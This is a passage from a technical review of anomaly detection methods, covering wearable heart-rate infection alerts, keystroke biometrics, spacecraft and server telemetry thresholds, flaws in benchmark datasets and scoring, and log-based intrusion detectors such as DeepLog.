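Participants recorded their symptoms and activities in the study's app. Those who tested negative most often linked red alerts to stress, intense exercise and alcohol. Others reported travel, poor sleep or a stay at high altitude, and one had a bacterial lung infection. Vaccination also set off alerts, most often on the first or second night after the dose. Over the winter holidays, red alerts were 1.4 times as common as usual, which Alavi and colleagues attributed to some mix of stress, drinking and travel.

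These records are limited evidence about causes, because people may be more likely to remember and record last night's wine after a red alert than after a green one. Alavi and colleagues acknowledge this bias and tried to reduce it by showing the alerts on a calendar, where participants could annotate any day.

Even so, all of these events can raise the heart rate at night, and NightSignal uses no other information about the body, so a red alert shows a change but not its cause. After a vaccination, for example, an alert can reflect the body's real response to the dose and still be a false warning of infection.

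The length of an alert helps somewhat in identifying infection. Runs of red days that participants annotated averaged 6.2 days in infected people and 3.5 days in those who tested negative. But a monitor that waited for a sixth red day before warning anyone would usually lose the three days' notice that made it useful.

The wearer can often identify what caused an alert. Someone who ran a marathon the day before can ignore it, while someone who did nothing unusual can take a test. This may be why 73% of the participants who answered a survey about their alerts found the frequency acceptable, despite the low precision. Alavi and colleagues suggest letting users choose their own sensitivity, so that a hospital worker could accept more false alerts to get earlier warnings.

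### A reconstruction network on the same task

Wallner, Berbuir and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Data Loss in Wearable Disease Detection with GAN-Based Imputation*, tested NightSignal alongside a detector that, unlike NightSignal, scores reconstruction errors. They gave watches to 300 adults in rural western Kenya and tested them for malaria every three weeks. The detector was an LSTM autoencoder that learned to reconstruct seven-night stretches of heart rate data from people without a confirmed infection.

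The autoencoder hardly distinguished infected sequences from healthy ones. It flagged 86% of the infected sequences and 88% of the healthy ones, and its AUROC was 0.53, close to chance. About half the heart-rate data were missing, so Wallner and colleagues filled the gaps with a second network trained on the American COVID-19 data. The autoencoder then flagged 89% of infected sequences and 84% of healthy ones, with an AUROC of 0.58.

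Wallner and colleagues nevertheless make the mistake of treating the autoencoder as an upper bound on what detection can achieve. They base this on its F1 score, which reached 0.78 after the gaps were filled, compared with 0.51 for NightSignal. But infected sequences outnumbered healthy ones by about two to one in the filled data, so a monitor that flagged every sequence would have an F1 score of 0.81.

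On the filled data, NightSignal caught 51% of infections and raised false alerts on about 7.5% of days. These figures are not strictly comparable with the autoencoder's, because the study counted infections by episode and false alerts by day, but a health worker could at least use NightSignal's results. The difference may be because the autoencoder learned what was normal from other people, while NightSignal compared each person with their own recent nights. The study did not test this explanation separately.

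The reported lead time is also weak evidence that the alerts tracked the disease. In 42 cases, NightSignal gave an alert only after the gaps were filled, and these alerts came 11.9 days before symptoms. Wallner and colleagues point out that malaria parasites take about 11.7 days to become detectable in the blood, but alerts scattered at random over a 21-day window would come 10.5 days early on average.

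### Recognising people by their typing

Keystroke dynamics is the study of whether typing rhythm can distinguish people. A computer could use that rhythm as a second check on a password, rejecting someone who types the right characters with the wrong timing. Here, a false alarm means rejecting the account's owner, and a miss means accepting an impostor.

*Keystroke Dynamics* provides the data and results of Killourhy and Maxion's 2009 comparison of 14 detectors. The researchers had 51 people type the same password, ".tie5Roanl", 400 times each over eight sessions at least a day apart. For each attempt they recorded 31 timings, such as how long the typist held each key and how long passed between one key and the next. Each detector learned from a person's first 200 attempts. The researchers then tested it on that person's last 200 attempts and on the first five by each of the other 50 people.

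They reported the equal-error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. The best detector was a simple distance, the scaled Manhattan distance, at 9.6%:

score = |x₁ − m₁|/a₁ + |x₂ − m₂|/a₂ + … + |x₃₁ − m₃₁|/a₃₁

Here x is a timing in the new attempt, m is the owner's average for that timing, and a measures how much the timing usually varies. If the timings were independent and each followed a Laplace distribution with scale a, the score would equal the surprise plus a constant. It is not a prediction error, though, because nothing forecasts the next keystroke from the earlier ones. Because the formula does not square the differences, one clumsy keystroke has less influence than it would in a Mahalanobis distance, which had an equal-error rate of 11.0%.

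Only one of the 14 detectors, a neural network that learned to reproduce the owner's timings, scored reconstruction errors. It ranked ninth, with an error rate of 16.1%. This is weak evidence about modern networks, but simple distance measures were hard to beat with 200 examples per person.

At an error rate of 9.6%, someone who logs in ten times a day would be wrongly rejected about once a day, and roughly one impostor attempt in ten would succeed. The test also favoured the detectors, because the owners had already typed the password at least 200 times and the impostors were new to it. Some impostors may therefore have been caught because of their inexperience. Killourhy (2012), in *A Scientific Understanding of Keystroke Dynamics*, found that impostors who had practised the password 150 times evaded detection more often. The best detector's error rate also ranged from 0% to 63% depending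 on the user, so an average rate is a poor guide to how well the system protects any one person.

### When the typist changes

Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, measured how quickly a stored typing profile goes out of date. They had 85 people type 40 passwords four times a week for eight weeks and compared four methods of matching a new attempt with an older profile. The table gives the methods' equal-error rates.

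| Method | Same week | One week later | Seven weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled Manhattan distance | 21.0% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Classifier built from decision trees | 17.2% | 20.6% | 27.0% |
| LSTM network | 27.2% | 29.0% | 37.1% |
| Transformer network | 14.6% | 18.4% | 25.5% |

The two neural networks convert each attempt into a list of numbers and measure its distance from the owner's stored attempts. The classifier learned from labelled pairs of attempts, some by the same person and some by different people. None of these methods scores prediction or reconstruction errors.

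All four methods got worse with time, and their ranking never changed. Even in the same week, the scaled Manhattan distance made about twice as many errors as in the 2009 comparison. The new test used different passwords and much less typing to build each profile, but Parkinson and colleagues could not isolate the cause. Error rates this high would make the methods unusable as a strict check, because thresholds that accepted only 1% of impostor attempts would have rejected 80% to 95% of genuine ones, depending on the method.

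Typing changes for ordinary reasons, including practice, variation in movement and new equipment. In the fifth week, participants switched from university computers to their own because of a COVID-19 lockdown, and the error rate rose by about half a percentage point. The study cannot fully separate the ageing of a typing profile from the effect of practice, because any comparison across seven weeks is between someone's first week of typing a password and their eighth. A profile from someone already used to the password might age more slowly.

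Parkinson and colleagues also set a new threshold for each gap, so their figures describe how well the methods could separate people if someone kept adjusting the threshold. With a fixed threshold, much of the extra error would probably be false rejections, as the owner's typing drifts from the stored profile.

### Updating the profile

The usual remedy is to keep updating the profile with new attempts. Killourhy tested a sliding window, in which the system scores five new attempts by the owner, adds them to the profile, drops the five oldest and retrains. With the false-alarm rate held at 5%, updating lowered the average miss rate for all three detectors he tested, whether the initial profile contained five attempts or 100.

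Choosing how much past data to keep takes judgement. NightSignal uses the median of every night so far. If a new medicine permanently raised someone's heart rate after a year of monitoring, the median would take about another year to reach the new level. Wallner and colleagues used a 28-day baseline, which would adjust within a month and stop the false alerts, but it would adjust just as readily to a slow illness and could miss it.

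With typing, an impostor can also corrupt the profile. Killourhy set this risk aside and updated profiles only with attempts he knew came from the owner. A deployed system can't confirm who is typing. If it learns from every attempt it accepts, an accepted impostor's typing enters the profile and makes the impostor's next attempt more likely to succeed. If the profile holds 50 attempts and each update replaces five, ten updates with the impostor's typing would remove the owner's typing altogether, and the system might then reject the owner.

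The system could learn only from attempts that match the profile very closely, but this would exclude the attempts that show how the owner's typing has changed. A safer approach is to update the profile only after the person has proved their identity in another way, such as with a code sent to their phone. Parkinson and colleagues recommend scheduling re-enrolment, in which the owner records a new profile. This also keeps an impostor's typing out if there is a separate identity check, but it takes some of the owner's time.

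## Spacecraft and server telemetry with thresholds that move

A spacecraft's normal prediction errors can change within a day, depending on what its operators have told it to do, whereas a typing profile goes out of date over weeks. A spacecraft may also send thousands of channels of telemetry (measurements taken while it runs), too many for anyone to retune each threshold by hand. Engineers at NASA and at the software company Numenta therefore designed monitors that recalculate the threshold from recent errors.

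### NASA's detector

*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for SMAP, a satellite that measures soil moisture, and the Mars rover Curiosity. Most spacecraft operators rely on fixed limits, such as a maximum temperature, which miss strange behaviour within those limits.

The detector uses a separate LSTM for each channel to forecast its next value from its previous 250 values and a record of the commands sent to the spacecraft. The command record helps in the same way as the control input in Malhotra and colleagues' engine study. The researchers chose separate networks because a single LSTM forecasts many channels poorly, and because engineers need to know which channel triggered an alarm.

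Even a good network misjudges sudden changes that are perfectly normal, which produces short spikes in the error. The detector smooths these with a moving average that gives recent errors the most weight. It then takes the smoothed errors from the last 2,100 minutes, or 35 hours, and tries thresholds between 2.5 and 10 standard deviations above their mean. Each candidate gets a score:

score = (Δμ/μ + Δσ/σ) / (n + r²)

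Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the errors in the window, and Δμ and Δσ are how much each falls if the detector leaves out every error above the candidate threshold. The detector leaves out n errors, which form r separate runs. The candidate with the highest score becomes the threshold. The rule uses the standard deviation only as a unit of measurement, so it does not assume that the errors follow a Gaussian or any other distribution.

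Suppose 2,060 of the 2,100 errors equal 1, twenty isolated spikes equal 4, and twenty consecutive errors equal 10 each. A threshold of 3.4 would flag all 40 large errors, in 21 runs. Removing them lowers the mean by 10% and the standard deviation by 100%, so the score is 1.10 / (40 + 21²), or 0.002. A threshold of 4.3 would flag only the long run. Removing it lowers the mean by 8% and the standard deviation by 68%, so the score is 0.76 / (20 + 1²), or 0.036. The detector therefore picks the higher threshold and ignores the isolated spikes.

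The formula gives a positive score to any threshold that removes at least one error, so the detector flags part of the window whenever an error lies more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Even if the errors were Gaussian, about 13 of 2,100 would exceed that level. The detector therefore needs a second step, called pruning, to discard weak alarms.

Pruning ranks the alarms by their highest error and keeps only those above a large enough drop. In an example from the paper, two alarms peak at 0.0140 and 0.0107, and the largest error below the threshold is 0.0099. The error drops 23% from the first alarm to the second, then 7% from the second alarm to the largest error below the threshold. With a minimum drop of 10%, the detector keeps the first alarm and discards the second.

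### The test on 105 anomalies

Hundman and colleagues searched incident reports from the two missions and labelled 105 anomalies, 69 on SMAP and 36 on Curiosity, across 82 channels. They counted an anomaly as found if any part of an alarm overlapped it.

| | Anomalies found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without pruning | 89 | 93 | 48.9% | 84.8% |
| With pruning | 84 | 12 | 87.5% | 80.0% |

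Pruning removed 81 false alarms and five correct detections, based on counts calculated from the published percentages. Recall was 90% for anomalies with extreme readings and 69% for those that were unusual only in context.

The precision is overstated, as Hundman and colleagues acknowledge, because the test included only channels with anomalies and only about five days around each anomaly. On SMAP, the detector raised 10 false alarms in about 430,000 readings. A pilot system for the same satellite monitored more than 700 channels and over a million readings a day, so at the same rate it would raise more than 20 false alarms a day.

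The pilot, which began in October 2017, found several real anomalies. But false alarms were a major obstacle to adoption, and the researchers warn that investigating even a couple of them can deter engineers. So for channels that raised too many alarms, they set a minimum alarm strength based on each channel's history.

Like the 28-day heart-rate baseline, a threshold set from the last 35 hours can also adjust to a problem that outlasts its window.

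### Numenta's anomaly likelihood

Server telemetry can be much noisier than a satellite's. Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, give the example of a website's load balancer, which shares incoming requests among servers. It is usually fast but has occasional random delays. An alarm for every delay would be useless, but engineers would want to know if the delays became more frequent.

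Their method, which Ahmad, Lavin and colleagues (2017) developed further in *Unsupervised real-time anomaly detection for streaming data*, is called the anomaly likelihood. Numenta's network predicts the next input and gives each reading a raw score from 0, if it predicted the reading perfectly, to 1, if it did not predict it at all. The monitor then compares two averages of these scores:

z = (m − μ) / σ

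Here m is the mean of the last 10 scores, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the last 8,000. The anomaly likelihood is the probability that a Gaussian variable is less than z standard deviations above its mean, not the probability that something is wrong. The alarm sounds when the likelihood reaches 0.99999, at a z of about 4.26.

The table compares a quiet stream with a noisy one.

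| | Quiet stream | Noisy stream |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run mean score | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Long-run standard deviation | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Recent average that raises an alarm | 0.135 | 0.73 |
| Recent average after nine typical scores and one score of 1 | 0.145 | 0.37 |

One completely unexpected reading is enough to raise an alarm in the quiet stream, while the noisy stream takes seven in the last ten. This is intended, but it also means the monitor can never raise an alarm in some streams. In a stream with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.15, the recent average would have to reach 1.14, which is impossible because the raw score cannot exceed 1.

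Ahmad and Purdy expect about one false alarm per 10,000 records, although a tail probability of 0.00001 corresponds to one in 100,000. Neither figure is reliable, because the formula compares an average of ten scores with the spread of single scores, and the scores are often not Gaussian.

A moving baseline can avoid repeated alarms after a lasting change. In one of Numenta's server examples, processor use rises and stays high. Numenta's detector raises an alarm and then adapts to the new level, while a detector from Twitter keeps raising alarms for several days. On a benchmark of 58 data streams, where a perfect detector would score 100, Numenta's detector scored 65.3, compared with 47.1 for Twitter's and 11.0 for random scores. However, Numenta also created the benchmark, and others soon questioned its quality.

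Hundman and colleagues applied a version of Numenta's rule to their own LSTMs' errors, with a window of 2,100 readings instead of 8,000. At a strict setting, it matched the precision of their pruned threshold but found 70 anomalies, compared with 84 for theirs. Most of the difference came from Curiosity, whose activities are less routine than a satellite's. They tuned their own rule for this experiment, which may have given it an advantage.

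### Anomalies that one line of code can find

Much of the later evidence for neural detectors comes from a few public collections, including NASA's and Numenta's. Wu and Keogh (2020) showed in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* that the anomalies in some of these collections are easy to find. They used a single line of code that flags a reading if its jump from the previous one exceeds a limit. Variants of this line solved 316 of the 367 series (86%) in a popular collection from Yahoo.

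They used the labels to choose the limit separately for each series, so the line of code is not a working detector. But it shows that most of the anomalies are so obvious that finding them is weak evidence of a neural network's ability.

Wu and Keogh judged that only about 10% of NASA's examples were even mildly challenging. In about half of them, the signal changes by many orders of magnitude. In others, a varying signal freezes at one value. A fixed limit would miss a sensor frozen at a normal value, but a check for three identical readings in a row would catch it. This may be why Hundman and colleagues could describe 41% of their anomalies as detectable only in context, while Wu and Keogh found most of the collection trivial. Hundman and colleagues did not compare their LSTMs with simpler forecasting models, so their results don't show whether the task needs a neural network.

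The labels are also unreliable. In one Curiosity channel, the signal freezes three times in almost the same way, but only one freeze is labelled, so a detector that found all three would have a precision of one third. Numenta's record of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies. One is attributed to the city's marathon but was caused by the clocks changing that day. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day and a large protest, but a detector that found only those events would score zero.

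In some NASA series, a single labelled anomaly covers more than half the test data, so a detector could hardly miss it. In the Yahoo series, anomalies tend to come near the end, so a program that always flags the last reading has a good chance of being right.

Wu and Keogh recommend abandoning these collections, and created a replacement in which each series has exactly one anomaly. Liu and Paparrizos (2024) object in *The Elephant in the Room* that real series often contain several anomalies, and that some of the anomalies in the replacement are artificial. They would also keep some easy cases, because sophisticated detectors still fail on them. This seems right, since easy cases can expose a bad detector even though passing them is poor evidence that a detector is good.

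### Random scores that look excellent

A flawed scoring rule called point adjustment made the results look even better. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2022) examined this rule, which is common in evaluating detectors. If a detector flags at least one reading in an anomalous stretch, point adjustment counts every reading in that stretch as detected, on the reasoning that one alarm is enough for an operator to act.

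Suppose a monitor flags 1% of readings at random. An anomalous stretch of 300 readings has a 95% chance of containing at least one flag, and the scoring then counts all 300 as detected. If 12.8% of readings are anomalous, as in the SMAP test data, and all the stretches are this long, the monitor has an expected recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.93. Its F1 score is about 0.94, even though its flags don't depend on the data.

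Kim and colleagues measured the effect on data from both spacecraft. They compared published detectors with random scores, with the size of the readings themselves, and with the reconstruction errors of an untrained network. The table gives F1 scores with and without point adjustment for some of these methods, including two of the published detectors.

| Detector | SMAP, adjusted | SMAP, unadjusted | Curiosity, adjusted | Curiosity, unadjusted |
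|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.961 | 0.227 | 0.931 | 0.190 |
| Size of the readings | 0.675 | 0.229 | 0.812 | 0.239 |
| Untrained network | 0.699 | 0.229 | 0.427 | 0.236 |
| OmniAnomaly, a reconstruction network | 0.805 | 0.227 | 0.899 | 0.207 |
| GDN, a network that learns how sensors relate | 0.708 | 0.252 | 0.903 | 0.217 |

With point adjustment, random scores beat all seven published detectors on data from both SMAP and Curiosity. Without it, none of the seven did better on the Curiosity data than simply using the size of the readings as the anomaly score. On the SMAP data, flagging every reading gives an F1 of 0.227.

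GDN, however, beat both the untrained network and scoring by the size of the readings on four of the five data sets. Point adjustment also distorts results less when anomalies are short. On the 28 servers that Alnegheimish and colleagues later used, where anomalous stretches averaged about 90 readings, random scores reached 0.804 and three published detectors scored higher.

Point adjustment inflates scores because one random flag inside a long anomaly can count as hundreds of correct readings, while a flag outside any anomaly counts as only one false reading. Hundman and colleagues' original precision and recall do not have this flaw. They also gave credit for any overlap, but each anomaly and each false alarm counted once, however long it lasted. Under that scoring, random flags on 1% of SMAP's readings would find at most 69 anomalies while raising thousands of false alarms.

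Without point adjustment, however, a useful detector can have very low recall, as Malhotra and colleagues' did. As a compromise, Kim and colleagues suggest applying the adjustment only when the detector has flagged more than a chosen share of the anomalous stretch. Liu and Paparrizos prefer VUS-PR, which averages the area under the precision-recall curve over different margins of tolerance around each anomaly, so an alarm that is slightly early or late still gets some credit.

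*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested whether random scores could also exploit the newer measures. They rarely could with a single random attempt per series. But if a researcher made several attempts and reported only the best, some measures rated random scores far too highly. Affiliation-F1 became misleading on a quarter of series after three attempts. The compromise from Kim and colleagues was much less affected, as were measures based on precision and recall, including VUS-PR.

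Even VUS-PR scores a random detector higher as the tolerance widens. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) corrects for this by subtracting a random detector's expected score and dividing by the largest possible improvement over that score. If a random detector averages 0.2 and the detector being tested reaches 0.4 out of 1, the corrected score is (0.4 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2), or 0.25.

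### Simple detectors and pretrained models

Liu and Paparrizos used VUS-PR to score 25 statistical detectors, 10 neural networks and five pretrained models on TSB-AD, a benchmark of 1,070 series from 40 data sets. They tuned the settings on separate series. Simple neural networks and statistical methods often beat the more elaborate networks, although neural networks showed promise on series with several channels.

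To expand TSB-AD, Liu and Paparrizos split some multichannel data into single channels and kept those on which at least one existing detector scored well. This removes channels with no useful information, but it may also remove anomalies that are hard for all current methods to detect. The ranking is therefore better evidence of how well detectors find familiar kinds of anomaly than of how well they find very subtle ones.

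Pretrained time-series models, also called foundation models, learn from large collections of series and can then forecast data from a new machine with little or no further training. Engineers could use them instead of training a separate network for every channel. Liu and Paparrizos found them promising for anomalies that are single odd readings.

A single odd reading is probably the easiest anomaly for such a model to detect, because the model makes its forecast before it receives any abnormal data. In a longer anomaly, its forecasts may start to follow the odd readings, as they could with the hot pump. The engineer would still need a baseline for each machine.

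Research practice is slowly improving. *PaAno* (2026) introduces a new detector, tests it on the TSB-AD benchmark, and drops point adjustment. *Detect, Explain, Interpret* (2026) reports that *TAB* (2025), another recent benchmark, compares 44 methods.

### What survives on European spacecraft

The European Space Agency (ESA) provides a better test of NASA's detector. For *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) worked with spacecraft engineers to label 14 years of data from one mission and three and a half from another. Anomalies and other unusual events make up less than 2% of the data, and the scoring penalises detectors that flag too many normal readings. The researchers adapted NASA's detector to this data and compared it with simpler methods.

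| Test | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission 1, 6 channels | NASA's, without pruning | 0.148 | 0.894 |
| Mission 1, 6 channels | NASA's, with pruning | 0.999 | 0.424 |
| Mission 1, 58 channels | NASA's, with pruning | 0.050 | 0.870 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | NASA's, with pruning | 0.978 | 0.540 |
| Mission 2, 11 channels | Isolation forest on short windows | 0.951 | 0.940 |
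| Mission 2, 47 channels | NASA's, with pruning | 0.058 | 0.964 |
| Mission 2, 47 channels | Fixed limit of five standard deviations | 0.203 | 0.972 |

An isolation forest scores how easily random splits of the data can separate a point from the rest.

NASA's detector did far better than any simpler method on a few channels of Mission 1. Pruning again removed nearly all the false alarms, but it reduced recall far more than in 2018. The case for neural forecasting is much weaker on Mission 2, where the isolation forest did best with 11 channels and a fixed limit did best with 47. With all channels included, no detector had a precision that an operations team could easily accept. Each extra channel is another source of false alarms, and because the channels are connected, one false detection often spreads to others.

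Two later studies report better results on all channels, but both need careful reading. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues retrained their detector every month on the previous month's data, without labels. On Mission 1, their LSTM autoencoder reached a precision of 0.852 and a recall of 0.408. On Mission 2, they used a clustering method instead, which reached a precision of 0.721 and a recall of 0.621.

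Their F0.5 scores, which favour precision over recall, are 0.700 and 0.698. A 2025 industrial system that also needs no labels scored 0.424 and 0.882, so the newer method is better on one mission and worse on the other. Alcarria and colleagues chose a method for each mission after analysing its complete data, including the anomalies, which an operator could not do in advance. On Mission 2, the detector flagged about 20% of normal readings, but its precision looks respectable partly because alarms less than six hours apart count as one.

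Their threshold moves much more slowly than NASA's. Each month it moves only 5% of the way towards the value calculated from the latest data. If normal errors suddenly doubled and stayed at that level, the threshold would take more than a year to get halfway to its new value. Like NightSignal's long memory, this helps detect slow faults but could cause months of false alarms after a harmless change, unless the monthly retraining brings the errors back down.

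Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, trained networks on labelled anomalies instead. On all of Mission 1's channels, their best network had a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.63, compared with 0.08 and 0.43 for a statistical method that used no labels. Labels plausibly help, but the size of the advantage is doubtful because the network's reported accuracy of 0.98 is impossible under the paper's own event-based formula, which would give 0.56. Nguyen and colleagues may have scored the networks on individual readings and the statistical method on events.

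Neither study tested a pretrained time-series model, although Kotowski and colleagues suggest that the ESA data would suit one.

Better forecasting would still leave the detectors unable to distinguish anomalies from "rare nominal events", which are unusual but expected or planned, such as manoeuvres and calibrations. The problem is especially clear on Mission 2, which has 31 anomalies and 613 rare nominal events. Because the detectors can't tell them apart, the main results count both kinds as events to detect. The isolation forest's recall of 0.940 therefore mostly reflects detecting events the operators already knew about. When Kotowski and colleagues scored the anomalies alone, no detector could accurately pick out the nine in the test data.

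Some of these events differ only in their cause. For example, a reset is a rare nominal event if an operator commanded it and an anomaly otherwise. A detector could use the command log to distinguish them, but the log for the two missions contains about 3.5 million commands, few of which relate to any labelled event. Kotowski and colleagues also suggest detectors that store a planned event after its first occurrence, so that later ones don't raise an alarm.

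## Computer logs scored by the probability of the next event

A spacecraft's command log is a list of events rather than measurements. Computers keep similar lists of logins, file operations and error messages, and an AI agent's tool calls take the same form. A monitor for such data scores each event by how likely it is, given the events before it.

### A list of normal system calls

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues used the simplest version, a list of what had happened before, in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996). They recorded system calls, a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. A program has to make such calls to do any damage.

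The list records which calls have appeared one, two or three places after each call. Suppose a normal run consists of open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. In a new run, the fourth call is "open" instead of "mmap". This change creates four pairs that are not on the list, such as an "open" directly after another "open". Eight calls contain 18 pairs at these distances, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

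Forrest and colleagues ran their main test on sendmail, a program that delivers email. They sent 112 varied messages through it, which produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 distinct pairs of calls up to five places apart. Other programs differed from this list on about 5% to 32% of pairs. Successful attacks on sendmail differed on only 0.3% to 4.2%, because most of the program's activity during an attack is normal.

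The mismatch rate was a poor guide to harm. A forwarding loop, in which two accounts keep sending each other the same message by mistake, scored 1.8%, while an attack that let an outsider modify files scored 0.3%. Forrest and colleagues also expected to miss an intruder who used someone else's account, since the programs would then make their usual calls.

The study provides little evidence about false alarms. The researchers added every mismatch from their test messages to the list, so those messages were certain to score zero. The researchers also had not yet tried the method on a mail server in daily use.

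### DeepLog

A list treats a pair that occurred once the same as one that occurs every second. *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017) instead used an LSTM to estimate probabilities. DeepLog reduces each log entry to its fixed text, so "Took 0.61 seconds to build instance" becomes "Took * seconds to build instance", and stores the number separately. The network reads the last ten entries by default and gives a probability to every possible next one. DeepLog flags an entry that is not among the g most probable, where g is usually 9.

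The table follows the deletion of a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. The messages are from the paper, and the probabilities are made up for illustration.

| Next entry | Probability | Rank | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance destroyed successfully | 0.90 | 1 | 0.11 |
| VM Stopped | 0.20 | 2 | 1.61 |
| Error from libvirt during unfilter | 0.0002 | 15 | 8.52 |
| Deleting instance files | 0.70 | 1 | 0.36 |

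DeepLog would accept the second entry, because several tasks write to the log at once and their order varies. It would flag the third.

A threshold on surprise would give the same result here, but the two rules can give different results. If one entry is almost certain to come next, the ninth most likely entry might have a probability of one in 100,000 and still pass a limit of nine. If twelve entries are equally likely, the same limit would flag three of them even though they are as likely as the other nine.

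The main test used logs from HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines. The logs contain about 575,000 sessions, each recording the history of one block of data, and experts had labelled 2.9% of them abnormal. Du and colleagues trained DeepLog on 4,855 normal sessions and counted a session as flagged if the model flagged any entry in it.

| Method | False alarms | Missed anomalies | F1 |
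|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis on event counts | 277 | 5,400 | 0.79 |
| Rules mined from event counts | 2,122 | 1,217 | 0.91 |
| Frequency of each entry given the previous one | 1,360 | 739 | 0.94 |
| DeepLog | 833 | 619 | 0.96 |

The third method resembles Forrest and colleagues' list, but it adds frequencies and uses only one step of memory. It performs nearly as well as the neural network.

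These results also show why g has to be so large. With g at 5, 99.8% of normal entries were among the candidates, and DeepLog missed only one abnormal session. But a session has about 19 entries on average, so if the remaining 0.2% were scattered at random, about 4% of normal sessions, or some 21,000, would raise false alarms. With g at 9, only 0.15% of normal sessions did.

### Numbers and corrections

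A log can contain the right messages in the right order and still record a fault, such as a machine taking ten times as long as usual to start. DeepLog therefore has a second set of LSTMs, one for each type of message, which forecast the numbers in each entry and the time since the previous entry. It fits a Gaussian to the squared errors on held-out normal data and flags an entry if its error falls outside a chosen interval, such as 99%. When Du and colleagues slowed a network at two points, DeepLog flagged both slowdowns. Two faults are too few to give a detection rate. The Gaussian is also as doubtful a fit for squared errors as it was for Davis and colleagues' absolute errors.

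DeepLog can also learn from operators' corrections. Suppose it predicts entry 1 after entries 1, 2 and 3, but entry 2 appears and triggers an alarm. If the operator reports that the alarm was false, DeepLog trains on that example and assigns entry 2 a higher probability the next time the same history occurs.

Du and colleagues tested this on the log of Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer whose messages changed over time. After training on the first 1% of the log, DeepLog caught every anomaly but flagged 40.1% of normal entries, and its precision was 0.16. With corrections, it flagged 1.7% of normal entries, or about 74,000 false alarms, and precision rose to 0.82. Du and colleagues assumed that a person would correctly report each false alarm. A real operator would tire long before reviewing them all, and any attack dismissed by mistake would become part of the baseline.

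The evidence on attacks is more limited. In three days of network security logs, DeepLog flagged five of six suspicious activities, but an intrusion detection system had already logged four of those five.

### Ranking what employees do

Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Western Washington University used surprise to decide what a security analyst should look at first. Their 2017 paper, *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams*, used synthetic records of 4,000 employees over 516 days, with 135 million events. Experts had inserted five scenarios in which an employee harms the company.

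For each employee and day, the system counts 408 kinds of activity, such as copying files from a removable drive between noon and 6 p.m. A neural network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each count, and the less probable the actual count is under that prediction, the higher its surprise. The day's score is the sum of these surprise values, so an analyst can see which activities made the day unusual. The network keeps learning as each new day's data arrives.

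The researchers then assumed that analysts could review only a fixed number of employee-days each day. The table shows the share of threats found, averaged over daily limits from 25 to 1,000 employee-days.

| Method | Average recall |
|---|---|
| LSTM, reconstructing the same day | 0.89 |
| Non-recurrent network, reconstructing the same day | 0.89 |
| Isolation forest | 0.87 |
| Non-recurrent network, predicting the next day | 0.81 |
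| LSTM, predicting the next day | 0.63 |

Prediction did worse than reconstruction, and the recurrent network's memory gave no advantage. Tuor and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that this is because the synthetic data have few patterns that last several days. The study is therefore evidence for scoring by surprise but not for forecasting.

With a review budget of 250 employee-days per day, the LSTM found 90% of the threats and let analysts skip 93.5% of the data. The test period had about 70 working days and 20 threatening employee-days, so analysts would review about 17,500 employee-days to find 18 threatening ones. At five minutes each, the reviews would occupy about three people full-time.

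In a second study, *Recurrent Neural Network Language Models for Open Vocabulary Event-Level Cyber Anomaly Detection*, Tuor, Baerwolf and colleagues (2017) used real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where an authorized team of testers had broken into accounts. They treated each line of the log as a sentence and trained an LSTM to predict its words or characters. A line's score was its average surprise per word or character, so lines of different lengths could be compared. The network trained on each day's log before scoring the next day's.

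The best network had an AUROC of 0.98 for single lines. It read each line in both directions, so it was filling in gaps more than forecasting, but a network that only predicted forwards reached 0.96. Giving the network a memory of the user's earlier lines did not help. The lines that exposed the testers seem to have been unusual even without that context, perhaps because they showed a user logging in to an unfamiliar computer.

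Fewer than one line in 100,000 was part of an attack. To catch 80% of the attack lines, the analyst would have to read 3% of the log, or at least 3,750 lines for every attack line found, even though the AUROC was almost perfect.

### Simple rules on the same benchmarks

HDFS and Blue Gene/L became standard tests for log detectors but, like NASA's spacecraft data, proved easier than they looked. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023) examined six public log collections in *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* and found that most anomalies have little to do with the order of events.

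Their code, published as *anomaly detection log datasets*, includes some very simple detectors. One ignores order and compares how often each type of event occurs in a session with the counts in normal sessions. On HDFS, it has an F1 score of 0.956, the same as DeepLog's to two decimal places. Rules based on pairs and triples of successive events do worse, at 0.85 and 0.88. (The count rule's threshold may be the best of several tried on the test data, which would flatter it a little.)

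On Blue Gene/L, the code flags any type of event that was absent from a sample of 1% of normal events. This rule takes less than a second and has an F1 score of 0.993, compared with DeepLog's 0.90 with corrections. The comparison favors the rule because its sample was drawn at random from the whole period, while DeepLog was trained on the first 1% and then tested on messages that did not yet exist during training. A rule that flags everything new would also have raised many false alarms under those conditions.

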